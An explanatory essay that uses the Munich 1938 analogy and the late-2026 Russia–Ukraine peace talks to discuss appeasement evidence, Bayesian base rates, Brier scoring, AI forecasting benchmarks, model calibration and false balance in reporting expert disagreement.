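*Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia still wants the rest of Donetsk, including land its army has failed to take. Zelensky is willing to freeze the war along the current front line. He puts the additional land Russia wants at 6,000 square kilometres and warns that Russia would lose a million troops taking it (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*).

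These concessions resemble Munich to different degrees. In 1938 Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to hand over a fortified border region that the German army had not conquered. Handing over the rest of Donetsk would be quite similar. A freeze would give up no land that Ukraine still controls, so calling it another Munich requires a further argument. A demilitarised zone falls in between, depending on whose troops would have to leave and who would keep the other side out.

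As of 5 December 2026, Russia and Ukraine had not reached a peace agreement. Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026) reports that the talks of 10 and 11 November produced a prisoner exchange but no breakthrough on territory. On 25 November Jared Kushner, one of Trump's envoys, said the talks had reached an impasse over territory, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine–U.S.–Russia talks deadlocked over territory, Kushner says* (2026). The White House wants a deal by early January, before Democrats take control of Congress. In Meduza's *European official fears Ukraine may have to make major concessions* (2026), a source says the Americans are in a hurry and Putin is not. Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) reports that, after American, European and Ukrainian officials met to agree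 their positions, the European Commission said they were "fully prepared" for talks with Russia. With terms changing this fast, a system should check the latest news and date its answer.

### What historians say about 1938

The Munich Agreement did not satisfy Hitler, whose troops marched into Prague less than six months later. Historians disagree about whether refusing his demands would have worked any better. Peden writes in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* that they have debated appeasement for six decades without reaching a consensus.

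Winston Churchill claimed in 1948 that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped Hitler ten years earlier. From the 1960s, revisionist historians with access to more government papers replied that Chamberlain had few good options. Britain faced Germany, Italy and Japan at once and could not afford to rearm quickly against all three. In 1993 Alastair Parker accepted much of this but argued that Chamberlain chose conciliation whenever he had a choice, and so lost any chance of effective deterrence. Andrew Stedman later examined the main alternatives, including alliances and faster rearmament, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler.

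Peden traces many of these disagreements to different assumptions about what would have happened under other policies. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Myth of the Munich Analogy* argues that because nobody tried a firm stand in 1938, the belief that it would have prevented war is speculation. Munich is therefore much better evidence for the lesson's prediction that appeasement will fail than for its claim that firmness would do better.

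Churchill also made the more modest claim that if war was coming anyway, 1938 was a better time to fight than 1939. By waiting, the Allies let Germany absorb Czechoslovakia's resources. John Charmley, a revisionist, doubted that Britain could have used the time better, since building aircraft faster would have produced obsolete machines. For Ukraine, the question becomes which side would rearm faster during a pause, and nobody can infer that from the events of 1938.

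Peden's evidence also complicates the usual objection that Hitler had no nuclear weapons. In 1937 the British Air Staff expected 60 days of bombing to kill 600,000 people. German raids killed 23,767 in the last four months of 1940. Harold Macmillan, who later became prime minister, recalled that people in the 1930s thought of air warfare rather as people in the 1960s thought of nuclear war. Both cases therefore involve fear of catastrophic escalation, but Chamberlain's advisers greatly overestimated the danger, whereas Russia's nuclear weapons really could kill millions.

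### Do concessions invite further demands?

The general argument against appeasement is that a state that yields once gets a reputation for weakness, so others challenge it. Treisman models this as a game in which a central state faces two possible challengers in turn, neither of which knows whether the state is strong or weak. Even a weak state may then fight the first challenger, at a loss, so that the second thinks it is strong and leaves it alone.

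Treisman then assumes that the state's resources are limited, which changes the result. Fighting the first challenger may now leave the state too weak to deter the second. If even resolute states concede for this reason, a concession is no longer evidence that a state lacks resolve. This result helps explain why a government with several rivals might give way to one of them. The argument applies better to the United States or Britain than to Ukraine, which has one enemy.

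With a single challenger, more depends on what that challenger wants. Treisman summarises a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a declining state doesn't know whether its opponent's aims are limited. The state does better to concede if they are, but otherwise it should fight as soon as possible, before it loses more ground. Treisman adds that conceding is never rational against an opponent who means to destroy the state in one go, but that it may help a state survive longer against one that makes limited demands one at a time, even if they never end.

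Evidence can test whether reputations work like this. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press examined German decision-making in the 1930s and argued that Hitler's government did not judge British and French threats by whether those countries had kept earlier commitments. He argued that leaders look instead at an opponent's present power and interests. Jonathan Mercer, drawing on psychology, similarly concluded that when an adversary backs down, leaders tend to attribute it to the circumstances of that crisis rather than to a weak will.

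Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, who described their research in War on the Rocks, think this work studied the wrong period. They argue that by the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the past to form their view of what the opponent cares about, so they have no need to mention it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over colonial possessions. Anyone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would miss that reasoning.

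They tested the idea on a data set of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. After allowing for military strength, geography and how often a country got into disputes, they found that one which had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The size of the effect depended heavily on which cases they counted:

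| Cases counted | Increase in the chance of a new challenge after yielding |
|---|---|
| All disputes and challengers | More than double |
| Only challengers other than the one the country had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Territorial challenges after yielding over territory | More than 15 times as high |

The last figure is a ratio, so it may support the Munich lesson less strongly than it appears to. New territorial challenges are rare in any one year, and 15 times a small risk may still be fairly small. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also counted a country as having yielded only if it did so without using force. Czechoslovakia in 1938 fits that description, but Ukraine does not after almost five years of fighting. They left out countries that fought and lost, because observers can read such a defeat as showing either resolve or a lack of it. Egypt, for example, lost the war of 1973 but showed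 that it was willing to fight a stronger enemy.

The evidence is weaker still for the version of the lesson in which a concession in Ukraine tempts another power to attack elsewhere. A sceptical reply in War on the Rocks accepted that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

### The case for the comparison and the case against it

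Someone defending the Munich comparison can start with Russia's conduct. It seized Crimea in 2014, signed ceasefire agreements over Donbas that year and the next, and launched a full invasion in 2022. It now demands land it has failed to conquer, and Zoria reports that its delegation went to Abu Dhabi to discuss Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire. Both suggest aims beyond Donetsk. Ukraine would also lose defensive positions, as Czechoslovakia did, so the next attack would be easier. In 1938, Britain and France promised to guarantee what was left of Czechoslovakia, but they did nothing when Germany dismantled it, so there is reason to doubt that guarantees alone would protect Ukraine.

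A critic can answer that the choice in 1938 was between a concession and a war that had not begun. Ukraine is already at war, so refusing a deal means more fighting, with no certainty of better terms later. Russia has also learned how much damage Ukrainian resistance can do, which Hitler never learned about the Czechs. A settlement could also include troops, weapons or NATO membership, and somebody would then be ready to enforce it, which was the most important thing Munich lacked.

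The critic's first point also makes it hard to test whether conceding works better than refusing. The question "Will Russia attack again?" has no clear meaning if the war never stopped. Comparing the two policies requires a common measure, such as how many people die over the next ten years or whether Ukraine is still independent after that time. Users may weigh these measures differently.

Munich is a reasonable warning against handing over unconquered territory in return for a promise. Russia's conduct since 2014 supports the same warning more directly, and that evidence doesn't depend on Putin resembling Hitler. Munich provides much less support for the claim that any territorial settlement leads to a wider war, and almost none for the claim that refusing one would bring peace.

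### From a base rate to a judgement

A base rate is only a starting point, and Bayes' rule shows how to adjust it for what is known about the particular case. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the outcome will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome will not happen. The numbers in the following example are invented.

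Suppose Ukraine hands over the rest of Donetsk, and we want to estimate the chance that Russia attacks again within five years. In the reference class, 40 per cent of settlements broke down within that time, so the initial odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 2/3. Russia's negotiators have been making demands about the security of the whole continent. Suppose the stronger side made demands this broad before 60 per cent of the settlements that broke down and 30 per cent of those that held. The likelihood ratio is then 60/30, or 2, and the new odds are 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

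Suppose the settlement also includes foreign troops who would fight if Russia attacked. If 10 per cent of the failed settlements had such protection and 30 per cent of the lasting ones did, the likelihood ratio is 1/3. The odds of failure fall to 4/9 and the probability to about 31 per cent. The same calculation with different reference classes gives the following results.

| Reference class (all figures invented) | Base rate | After Russia's wide demands | With foreign troops as well |
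|---|---|---|---|
| Any state that gave up land to a stronger neighbour | 20% | 33% | 14% |
| Only settlements that ended a war still being fought | 40% | 57% | 31% |
| Only those where the stronger side had broken an earlier agreement | 70% | 82% | 61% |

Changing the reference class moves the final estimate from 14 to 61 per cent, a bigger shift than either piece of evidence produces. A system that gave only the middle figure would hide the effect of that choice. It could instead tell the user that the risk is probably substantial, that it depends largely on how much weight Russia's broken agreements deserve, and that enforceable protection would reduce it under every definition of the class.

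The arithmetic also makes it easy to count the same fact twice. Someone who chooses the third class because Russia broke earlier agreements shouldn't then raise the odds again for the same reason. A system also shouldn't adjust the odds for every new report of Russia's demands, since ten articles about one negotiating position are roughly one piece of evidence. Otherwise, it could become nearly certain without learning anything new.

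## Stating confidence and checking it against outcomes

It takes a long series of forecasts to show whether a system's percentages deserve trust, because a single outcome can't show whether a 57 per cent chance of another Russian attack was the right figure. The usual measure for such a series is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

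Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose people call five territorial settlements "another Munich", meaning that the stronger side will attack again within five years. Three AI systems each estimate the chance of an attack for each settlement, and the stronger side attacks in two of the five cases. All the numbers are invented.

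| Settlement | Attacked again? | Case-by-case system | Base-rate system | Alarmist system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Second | Yes | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Third | No | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Fourth | No | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Fifth | No | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.068** | **0.240** | **0.328** |

The case-by-case system's squared errors are 0.04, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.068. The base-rate system gave every settlement a 40 per cent chance of failure, and 40 per cent failed, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its forecasts were all the same, they were no help in telling a dangerous settlement from a safe one. The alarmist system identified the two most dangerous settlements, but its percentages were so high that it scored worse than a system that used no information about individual cases.

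Five forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck, so imagine a hundred settlements, of which 40 fail. A system gives 40 of them a 70 per cent chance of failing, and 28 do. It gives the other 60 a 20 per cent chance, and 12 do. Its calibration is also perfect, but it scores 0.18, while always saying 40 per cent scores 0.24. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score to reveal this difference:

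Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Resolution measures how far the outcome rate in each group of forecasts is from the base rate. Here it is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.06. The calibration error is zero, so the score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.18.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied this split to forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. On events after the model's training, calibration error was 0.012, resolution was 0.034 and uncertainty was 0.215, for a total of 0.193. The model's probabilities were close to how often events actually happened, but they did little to separate the events that happened from those that didn't. The model had no web search, and the newest version tested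 was Opus 4.6, so current systems that can read the news should do better.

The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that it is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by giving the probability they actually believe. If someone believes q and reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

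which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent can expect 0.21 by saying so and about 0.27 by saying 95 per cent to sound decisive.

### Turning a lesson into a question

The invented forecasts had a deadline and a test, but few political analogies have either. One commentator might say that the United States is going the way of Weimar Germany, and another that government spending will bring back the 1970s. The second claim is easy to convert into a testable forecast, such as "According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American consumer prices will rise by more than 8 per cent in some twelve-month period ending before December 2028." This forecast includes an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for checking the result.

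The Weimar claim is harder to test. The prediction "The United States will not hold congressional elections in November 2028" is clear, but the commentator may reply that a democracy can decay while elections continue. "Before then, the administration will publicly refuse to obey a judgment of the Supreme Court" may be closer to what they fear. An AI system can offer both predictions and ask which the commentator would accept as a test. Believers and doubters expect different results from a useful test, and both sides should agree to it before anyone knows the answer.

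Models are not always good at writing such questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in the firm's trials AI systems had assumed the existence of data that did not exist, written ambiguous tests and missed the political context. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding such faults, but careful people make similar mistakes. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a model open problems in mathematics and found that two of its solutions answered the problem as worded but not as intended, because the wording left out a condition. A political question can fail in the same way, for example if its wording allows a single stray drone to count as an "attack".

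Many lessons are also conditional. The forecast "If Ukraine gives up the rest of Donetsk, Russia will attack again" can be scored only if Ukraine gives it up. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new measurement.

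Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the question behind the analogy. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, in which case the answer is yes even if their victory does no harm. Similarly, if Ukraine's army were failing, both a concession and another attack would be more likely. One remedy is to make separate forecasts for a strong and a weak Ukrainian army and see whether conceding still makes a difference in each case. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

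### Claims that have no outcome

Whether a government should be called "fascist" depends on the definition, and whether the bankers of 2008 deserved blame depends on a standard of conduct, so no future event will settle either question. If a system attaches "80 per cent" to either claim, nobody can check that number against an outcome, though there are three partial substitutes for such a check.

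The most useful kind of verdict depends on a stated definition. If fascism requires a state that has eliminated its opponents, the United States did not qualify in December 2026, when the opposition was about to take control of Congress. If a cultural revolution requires mass violence with official backing, the toppling of statues in 2020 was not one. It was one if the term requires only crowds attacking the symbols of an old order. Once the definition is stated, a system can check each verdict against records. The weakness is that the choice of definition may decide the verdict, so a system should choose definitions that scholars or the speaker actually use and say when they lead to different verdicts. The same approach works for judgments of blame, which depend on a stated principle instead of a definition.

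A system could instead forecast how a particular group of experts would judge the claim. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks academics to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, so anyone can predict the next average and check the prediction. This scores how well the system predicts expert opinion, which it could do perfectly without having any reason to think that opinion correct. The experts may be wrong or share a political outlook. The method is particularly weak for moral judgements, on which historians and political scientists have no special authority. It also works only if somebody carries out the survey, because a forecast about an imaginary panel of historians can't be checked.

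The remaining substitute is to check that a system's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a system estimates a 30 per cent chance of a new attack if foreign troops protect Ukraine, a 60 per cent chance if they don't, and a 50 per cent chance that they will. The overall chance of an attack must then be 45 per cent, so if the system puts it at 70 per cent, at least one of its estimates is wrong. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example in which three components of an AI system estimated the chances of different results for the 2026 Senate majority. Each estimate was reasonable on its own, but together they came to about 110 per cent.

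Consistency checks take little effort and don't require a known outcome, so they also work for verdicts about definitions. If a system calls one leader authoritarian for ignoring a court, it should not treat the same act as irrelevant when another leader does it. But passing these checks doesn't show that an answer is true, because someone who consistently applies the belief that every concession leads to war will pass them all.

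### Political experts as forecasters

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the 284 experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. Fame and long experience did not make them more accurate, but their style of thinking mattered. The experts Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big idea, did worse than the "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted all of them. A commentator who sees Munich in every crisis reasons like a hedgehog, so Tetlock's finding is another reason to look for several past cases before settling on one.

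Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and identified a small group of especially accurate ones, whom it called superforecasters. The tournament showed that some people can forecast politics well over months, but most of the questions covered between a month and a year, so it gave little evidence about predictions five or ten years ahead.

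The firm Good Judgment, which grew out of that team, still publishes their forecasts. The day before the November 2026 elections, it recorded superforecasters' estimates for 16 US Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket's prices. Both figures assume the Democrat won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, but the superforecasters would still be ahead if she lost. They gave the eventual winner in South Carolina only a 30 per cent chance. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since events given a 30 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten.

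### AI systems against skilled humans

AI systems were clearly worse than the best human forecasters until 2025, and by late 2026 the leading ones were roughly level. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters answered its questions in 2024 and easily beat the best language model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, which often require judgement about novel events.

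Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with human forecasts from two years earlier, a point the institute had already made in its caveats. The machines and the human forecasters also answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

A direct contest avoids that problem. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of its professional forecasters against the ten best bots, also combined as a team, on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished only 0.26 points per question ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12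 points behind the professionals, so the near tie is stronger evidence about the best systems than about ordinary ones.

Most of the best systems are specialised programs that search the news repeatedly and combine several forecasts. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville thinks language models are now close to the best humans on political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of the change to research that no human has time to do. One system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

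Some of this success comes from other people's forecasts. ForecastBench includes the market price in its questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined how much the entrants added to it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due, and none demonstrably beat it. This was a demanding standard, because the price the entrants had seen was ten days older. But the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models' accuracy on the benchmark was almost no evidence of independent judgement.

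Using other forecasts still makes sense when they exist. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared several methods on 4,974 questions. The best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, and an outside forecast, corrected for past errors, scored 0.076. Combining the two improved the score slightly, to about 0.073. If a market already has a price for the event an analogy predicts, an AI system should start from that price and explain any departure from it.

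There is much less evidence on political questions alone. In the test by Li, Li and Cong, two versions of Claude Opus scored 0.102 and 0.229 on geopolitics, a large difference, but one based on only 34 questions. Good Judgment also noted in April that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly short-range. A system can therefore claim some skill at forecasting next month's politics, but nobody has shown that it can judge whether a peace will last until 2031.

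Human and AI forecasters may also rely too heavily on the past when conditions are changing quickly. Alexander notes that the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in November.

### Whether models know how much they know

A system can forecast well on average and still be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on questions with known answers. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, from their sex and present age, they put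 their chance of success at 34 per cent, but the true figure was about 10 per cent. Models that reason before answering had much smaller errors on this task. Most disputed analogies raise hard questions, so answers about them are more likely to be overconfident than underconfident.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, about a quarter of them on politics or elections. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by always giving the base rate. It assigned a probability above 90 per cent to 20 events, of which 14 happened, and below 10 per cent to 36 events, of which seven happened.

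Nel reports far worse calibration for GPT-5.2, but that result is doubtful. The model was told to give the chance that the answer was "yes", and only one of its 300 figures was below 50 per cent. Yet 65 per cent of its answers were right, on questions where only 40 per cent of the outcomes were "yes", so it must often have answered "no". It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer. Users can misread a number in the same way. If someone asks whether the Munich comparison holds and a system replies "No, 80 per cent", the 80 per cent could be the chance of another war or the chance that the system is right. The system should state the number in the same sentence as the claim it applies to.

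More capable models have not always been better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. It also found that two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 suitable problems, it gave itself an average chance of 62 per cent but solved 10 per cent, for a Brier score of 0.351. It was right about which problems were more promising, though. It solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75 per cent or higher, but only five of the other 70.

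Much like the alarmist system in the table, the model therefore produced a useful ranking, but its percentages were not usable. Part of the gap may come from selection, since a model that picks problems it expects to solve will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. A system could make a similar mistake if it searches history for the most striking parallel and then rates how good that parallel is.

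Training explains some of the overconfidence. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites research showing that this rewards answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Another common method rewards a model only for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, so a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model expressed doubt or certainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised the average confidence of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from about 88 to over 98 per cent, although it still made mistakes.

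Developers can change the reward to score a model's stated confidence as well as its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training that does this with a proper scoring rule. The training improved calibration even on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where ordinary training, which scores only the answer, made it substantially worse.

It is also possible to correct the numbers afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts hedged too much, staying too close to 50 per cent, and whose developers fixed this with a method called Platt scaling. In terms of odds, it works like this:

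new odds = c × (old odds)^a

Developers choose a and c to fit the system's record on past questions. If c is 1 and a is 1.5, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 78 per cent. An overconfident system needs an a below 1, which moves its forecasts towards 50 per cent. The quality of the correction depends on the record, so settings that suit forecasts of next month's elections may not suit predictions about the next five years, for which hardly any record exists.

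### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead if it is worded vaguely. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they took it to mean, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The phrase "a strong possibility" in the 1976 swine flu memorandum had the same defect, since most of the advisers had privately thought a pandemic unlikely.

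Experiments have found that ordinary readers differ as much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, gives phrases such as "very likely" fixed numerical meanings. *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) reports a study in which Americans were asked what probability such phrases conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports. Readers tended to place them closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied with their ideology and views on climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase made their interpretations more consistent and closer to the official meaning.

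The link with ideology is a particular problem for political analogies. If a system tells two opponents that democratic collapse is "unlikely", one may hear 5 per cent and the other 35, and each can believe that the system agreed with them. Adding a number, as in "unlikely, about 10 per cent", leaves less room for this misunderstanding. Numbers are most useful when the claim can be tested by a set date, when someone has to make a decision, or when the user wants to compare two risks. A plain statement is enough for a well-documented fact, such as the date of the Munich Agreement.

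### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

Many historians would say that nobody can know whether the chance of another war is 57 per cent or 60, and that giving either figure makes a guess look like a measurement. That is a real danger, and Li, Li and Cong warn that people tend to trust numerical forecasts more than their reliability justifies, especially in finance and policy. The estimates for Ukraine also depended heavily on the choice of reference class, so there was little basis for a figure as precise as 57 per cent.

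However, vague words lose information too. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament to the broad categories that common probability words stand for. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and not only for the most extreme probabilities or the shortest time horizons. Forecasters had been distinguishing between probabilities that a word like "likely" groups together.

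A system can round its probabilities to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent, and so avoid appearing too precise, with almost no effect on its expected Brier score. If the true chance is 57 per cent, saying 60 adds (0.60 − 0.57)² = 0.0009 to the expected score. Saying "likely" to a reader who takes it to mean 75 per cent adds 0.032, about 36 times as much.

An AI system is more honest if it gives a range rather than a single figure when the answer depends on a choice that evidence can't settle. For a settlement with foreign troops, it might say "between about 15 and 60 per cent, depending on how much weight you give the agreements Russia has broken". Developers who want to check the system's calibration should also record one best estimate, because a range wide enough to cover every outcome can never be wrong.

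The objection holds for claims with no outcome. "There is a 70 per cent chance that the bankers deserved the blame" could mean that 70 per cent of ethicists would agree, that the facts are uncertain, or only that the system feels fairly sure. It is better to keep percentages for the uncertain facts behind the judgement, such as whether the bankers knew about the risks.

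## Reporting expert disagreement in proportion

Most users can't work out what bankers knew in 2007 or what might have deterred Hitler, so they rely on people who have studied those questions. When the experts disagree, an AI system has to explain each view and convey how common it is among them. Journalists have struggled with this for decades, and a good deal of research examines false balance in their work.

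### Climate change in the newspapers

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered the causes of global warming between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 relevant stories in a random sample of 636, just under 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35 per cent mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff thought came closest to the science. The rest either left out the sceptics or favoured them, in about equal numbers. In 1988 and 1989 most stories had emphasised the human contribution, but this changed in 1990 as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news.

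Researchers often cite this study as evidence of a continuing problem, and a language model trained on their papers could easily repeat the 53 per cent figure as current. McAllister, Daly and colleagues published a new count in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), covering 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90 per cent represented the science accurately. Only 150, or just under 6 per cent, were falsely balanced, and another 113 denied or played down the human role. The two counts covered different newspapers, and the later one included letters and editorials, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the improvement. But false balance about the causes of climate change was clearly uncommon in the later sample.

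### What readers take from two opposing quotations

Counting articles doesn't show what readers conclude from them. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested readers' conclusions using film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films, five with excellent reviews and five with mixed ones. Some also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100.

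In the first experiment, people who had read the excerpts gave the well-reviewed films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the counts. When Koehler had participants rate each excerpt to make them pay attention to it, the gap grew to about five points. In both experiments, the excerpts barely changed estimates for the films with mixed reviews.

Koehler then ran a study on economics, in which 393 participants each read one statement and saw how a panel of economists had voted on it. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars; 93 per cent of the panel agreed and 2 per cent disagreed. Another was that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of low-skilled workers; 38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

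The comments made participants see less agreement among the experts on the lopsided questions, and less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. They had little effect on the questions that divided the panel. So quoting one expert from each side seems misleading when most experts agree, but fairly harmless when they are split. The effects were small, however, and Koehler chose topics on which few people had strong opinions.

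In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, Terzian (2025) explains why readers make this mistake. If the only two painting experts in a university department disagree about who painted a picture, someone who knows nothing about art can reasonably suspend judgement. A reader who sees two experts disagree in a news report may reason the same way. But the reporter may have chosen those two because they disagree, and the reader can't see how many other experts would have sided with one of them. Koehler's participants could see how many experts took each side but still didn't fully allow for the imbalance.

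### Correcting the impression

Journalists can also tell readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested these weight-of-evidence statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of how far experts agreed, even when a mainstream view appeared next to it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no such drop, and in some respects they ended up closer to the evidence than before. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies* (2016) also found that telling readers how experts were divided could reduce their uncertainty.

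These results are consistent with Koehler's finding that percentages did not prevent the distortion, because he compared people who saw percentages and comments with people who saw percentages alone. A statement about the consensus can correct much of the distortion, even though a matched pair of quotations still weakens its effect.

An AI system should also say plainly when most experts hold one view. Giving that view five sentences and the minority view one is probably not enough. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Viewers were no better protected from the opponents' claims when five advocates of vaccination faced one opponent than when three faced three. A warning about false balance before the debate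 did help, at least among highly educated people such as students.

Results on heated political questions are less encouraging. Jenkins and Gomez (2024), in *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?*, ran experiments on beliefs about voter fraud shortly before and after the November 2020 American election. False balance mostly had no effect. Before the election, a journalist's explicit correction of the fraud claim reduced belief in it equally among Democrats and Republicans. Afterwards, the correction no longer worked on Republicans. Rode et al. (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that messages about the scientific consensus shifted attitudes to climate change by only 0.09 standard deviations.

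Proportionate reporting will therefore not change many minds, though none of these experiments used a chatbot. It is still worth doing because a user who asks what experts think should get an accurate answer.

### When experts disagree about a word

Expert opinion is easier to report on climate change than on most historical analogies because researchers have measured the consensus. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* reports that surveys of climate scientists and reviews of their publications both found about 97 per cent agreement on human-caused warming. Hardly any disputed analogy has a figure like that, and polling experts on an analogy as a whole might not tell us much.

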